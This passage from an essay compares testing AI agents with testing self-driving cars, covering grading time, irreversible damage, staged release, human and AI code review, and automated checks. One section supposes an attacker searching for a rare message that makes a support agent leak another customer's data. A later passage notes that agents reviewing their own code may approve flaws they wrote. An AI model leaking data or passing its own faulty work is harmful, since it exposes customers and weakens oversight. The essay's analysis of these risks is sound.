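The table also assumes that grading is instant. If a person needs a minute to check each support task, 20 full-time graders would take 21 weeks to check the million tasks that the agents finish in 33 hours. If each coding task takes an hour to check, the same graders would need more than 12 weeks to check the 10,000 tasks in the 1-in-100 column, which take ten days to run. With human grading, adding more copies of the agent soon does almost nothing to shorten the test.

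### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which recommends measuring how well a system recovers as well as how often it fails. A developer can reverse a bad code change in minutes or restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can take back a leaked list of passwords, and a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

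An agent can need fewer nines if most of its failures are caught and few would do permanent damage. Suppose an agent fails on one task in 100, tests and review catch 90% of its failures, and one failure in 100 would do permanent damage if it got through. Permanent damage then happens once in 100,000 tasks, although the agent itself has only two nines (a 99% success rate).

The checks also make permanent damage easier to measure. A tester who waited for 100 cases of permanent damage would need 10 million tasks. By also counting the failures that the checks caught, and asking which would have done permanent damage, the tester could find 100 such cases in a million tasks. But this estimate is accurate only if the checks catch dangerous mistakes as often as harmless ones. Ordinary tests check whether a program works, so a program that leaks data can still pass them. If the checks missed every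 dangerous mistake, permanent damage would happen once in 10,000 tasks, ten times as often as estimated.

Drivers correct most of their mistakes too, as Vance's reader said, but they have only seconds to do it, while an agent's user may have hours or days. The extra time is an advantage for software if somebody notices the mistake. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet can affect decisions for months before anyone checks it.

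A company can also restrict what the agent can do. Vance worked on a voice system for McDonald's drive-throughs in which the language model couldn't write its own replies, and people approved every spoken line in advance. An agent without permission to delete records or send money can't do either by mistake, and a permission rule is much easier to check than a neural network. Restrictions also make the agent less useful, so companies will be tempted to relax them.

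### Releasing in stages

A software company can give a new version to 1% of its customers and withdraw it within minutes if something goes wrong. Suppose its agent handles a million tasks a day and normally fails on one in 10,000. A new version that fails ten times as often would cause about ten failures on its first day with 1% of customers, instead of the usual one. It would cause about 1,000 if the company released it to everyone.

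Small changes take much more testing to detect. Detecting a 20% improvement at this failure rate takes about 5.2 million tasks per version, which would take 520 days at the 1% stage. Giving each version half the customers would shorten the test to less than 11 days, with about 950 failures during that time.

Customers would bear those failures, but most of them would also have happened under the old version. That seems a good defence of testing this way in a service people already use. The defence is weaker when the agent replaces a person who made fewer mistakes, or when one failure can ruin somebody. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set a reliability threshold for agents before release, as aviation regulators do for aircraft. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation can provide some of the evidence before release, though not for very rare failures.

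Staged release also depends on failures appearing quickly. A customer who gets the wrong refund may complain the same day, but a security hole in new code can go unnoticed for a year, by which time every customer has the new version.

### Human review

If an agent fails once in 100 tasks and a reviewer catches 95% of its failures, a failure gets past the reviewer only once in 2,000 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "discount" on the reliability an agent needs. Review can't lower the reliability a self-driving car needs in the same way, because nobody can review a turn before the car makes it.

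However, companies cannot copy reviewers as they can copy agents. Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep up because senior engineers could read code faster than junior engineers could write it, but that this is no longer true when agents write the code. Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?* that changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year and lines of code per change rose 106%, which together imply about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes that people reviewed within 24 hours fell.

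*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, which is some reason to doubt the figure. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) cites a Harvard study that tracked the work of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms as support for the same view.

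Code review checks each piece of work instead of comparing versions of the agent, so it isn't quite an evaluation bottleneck. A review queue limits how much people can use an agent, even if its developer can still improve it just as quickly. But companies have to review so much partly because nobody has measured how reliable the agents are on each company's own code. A company that could show its agent made a serious mistake only once in a million changes could stop reviewing most of them.

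Like safety drivers, reviewers may pay less attention as the software improves. A reviewer who checks ten changes a day from an agent that fails once in 1,000 changes will see a fault about once every 100 working days. Few reviewers are likely to keep reading carefully for that long.

AI reviewers could help with the volume of code changes. Osmani has agents sort the queue of incoming changes and says this has transformed how he works. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports that, among 2,590 people surveyed at a large software company, those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up. AI review may still help, since the most overloaded teams may have been the first to try it.

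### Attackers and changing tools

Software agents also face attackers who look for rare failures on purpose. Suppose one message in 10 million would make a support agent reveal another customer's data. A test of a million ordinary messages would probably miss it, and so would months of normal service. But an attacker can also run many trials in parallel, perhaps on a copy of the same model, to find that message and then send it 1,000 times.

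Defenders can run the same search before attackers do, and replay every known attack against each new version overnight. But these tests can't establish a failure rate, because it depends on what attackers try next. Cars have a milder version of this problem. Karpathy mentioned people who put traffic cones on Waymo's cars, but one person can stop only one car at a time that way.

Ordinary changes can make old results unreliable too. The support test in the last column of the table takes 139 days. If the company updated its refund system every month, the agent's tools would change four times before the test finished. A reader of *AI demands unprecedented reliability* doubted that an AI system that was 99.9% reliable would stay that way for long without continual work. Road layouts and traffic laws change more slowly, but Waymo's school-bus fault shows that a developer's own updates can also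 make old results unreliable.

Another reader of the same post suggested copying nuclear engineers, who assume every cooling system will eventually fail and shape the floor beneath the reactor to separate the molten fuel. For an agent, the equivalent might be a daily spending cap or a backup it cannot delete. These protections limit the damage from mistakes nobody predicted, and they keep working when the frequencies change.

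### Five kinds of work

The importance of these differences varies greatly between jobs.

| Work | Running trials | Grading | Permanent damage | Most likely limit on testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with strong tests | Minutes to hours, easy to copy | Mostly automatic | Rare before release | Faults the tests don't cover |
| Customer service | Minutes, easy to copy | Partly automatic | Privacy leaks, some payments | Realism of simulated customers |
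| System administration | Minutes to days, needs a copy of the system | Automatic for known faults | Deletions, long outages | Rare, severe failures |
| Robots | Seconds to hours, one machine per trial | Sensors and people | Injuries, breakages | Number of machines |
| AI research | Hours to months, heavy use of computing | Expert judgment | Usually little, if someone finds the error | Experts' time and computing |

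Agents that write code with strong tests are the least likely to face the same limit as cars. A developer can run thousands of attempts at once and throw away the bad ones, and a mistake does little harm until someone releases the program. Customer service agents are nearly as easy to test for common failures. But simulated customers may be much more polite and consistent than real ones, so the measured failure rate can be wrong no matter how many trials the company runs.

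System administration seems to be the software job most like driving. An agent that does 1,000 maintenance jobs a day on a company's system and wipes a database once in 100,000 jobs would wipe one about every 100 days. Ruling out that rate takes 300,000 jobs without such a failure. If each job takes five minutes, running them on 100 copies of the system would take about ten days. However, the copies may leave out old, undocumented parts of the real system, where the agent is most likely to do something disastrous.

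Like cars, robots need hardware. If a household robot injures someone once in a million one-minute tasks, 100 robots working continuously could complete the 3 million tasks needed for a zero-failure bound in three weeks. Detecting a 20% improvement in that injury rate would take them 18 years. Slow robots behind a fence need much less evidence, because they can hardly hurt anyone. *No Priors*, a set of notes on a 2026 interview with Karpathy, records that he expects digital work to change first and physical work to follow, partly because of his experience with cars.

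Unlike in driving, failures are common in AI research, but each trial can take days and it may be hard to tell whether the result was any good. OpenAI says that people still choose its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared two models as research assistants by having each participant spend up to eight hours making a training program run faster. After about 4.4 hours, people using the newer model, Claude Fable 5, matched what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A study with 20 people per model would take 320 hours of skilled work to make one such comparison, even on a task chosen because it is easy to score.

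Testing an agent that does AI research may also require training new models to see whether its ideas work. Testing then competes with other training for the same computers, which makes it hard to tell whether testing or training is limiting progress.

### Other explanations for the slow progress of cars

If testing was never the main obstacle for self-driving cars, their history is weaker evidence about agents. Patel suggested several other explanations for the cars' slow progress. Much of the decade went into basic perception and common sense, which agents now get from general-purpose models. Putting an agent to work in a new field might therefore be more like taking finished driving software to another city. A car's software also has to react almost instantly, which limits the size of the model. Every new robotaxi requires a car, while another copy of an agent needs only computing time.

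Karpathy accepted the point about cost, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". He was less sure that general-purpose models provide so much without extra work, since they still have many gaps. He added other obstacles, including law, insurance and public attitudes. He also said robotaxis weren't yet economical, and that remote staff were more involved than passengers might think.

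These explanations probably account for most of the delay. Tesla blamed a shortage of training compute before it blamed testing, so if testing ever became its main limit, that happened only after the software was fairly good.

But agents may still face the problem. If they start with the perception and common sense that took car companies years to build, they could much sooner reach the stage where testing is slow. Some of the other obstacles also involve testing. Regulators and insurers want evidence of safety, much of which comes from test driving. Remote human assistants let cars operate before their software can handle everything alone.

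### Automated grading

Many programmers expect better automatic checks to remove the limit. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, describes building software under the rule that he won't read any of its code. He relies on tests, restrictions and monitoring instead. He expects others to follow, as they did when AI took over writing code.

He may well be right about a lot of ordinary software. A good check takes almost no effort to repeat, and developers can use it for training as well as testing. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* summarises his view that tasks with reliably checkable results improve fastest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much where correctness is harder to verify. If so, agents will gain nines of reliability fastest in the jobs where they are easiest to test, and testing may never become a bottleneck there.

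Even for code, existing tests miss a lot that reviewers care about. Human maintainers rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). They objected to poor code quality and broken conventions, so many of the rejected changes may have worked. Still, a company that merged every change that passed would be accepting work that its own engineers would reject.

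Using another AI model to grade the agent's work covers more, but the grader may miss the same problems the agent missed. In the survey that Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written. If a model writes a security hole because it doesn't recognise the danger, it will probably approve the hole when it reviews the code.

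The grader also needs testing, and the same arithmetic applies. To show that it misses fewer than one real failure in 1,000, developers would have to test it on about 3,000 real failures, and it would have to catch them all. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks would need 30 million tasks to produce that many failures, and someone other than the grader would have to find them. Planting faults is far quicker, but developers can plant only the kinds they have thought of, so the grader could catch all 3,000 planted faults and still miss the ones the agent makes.
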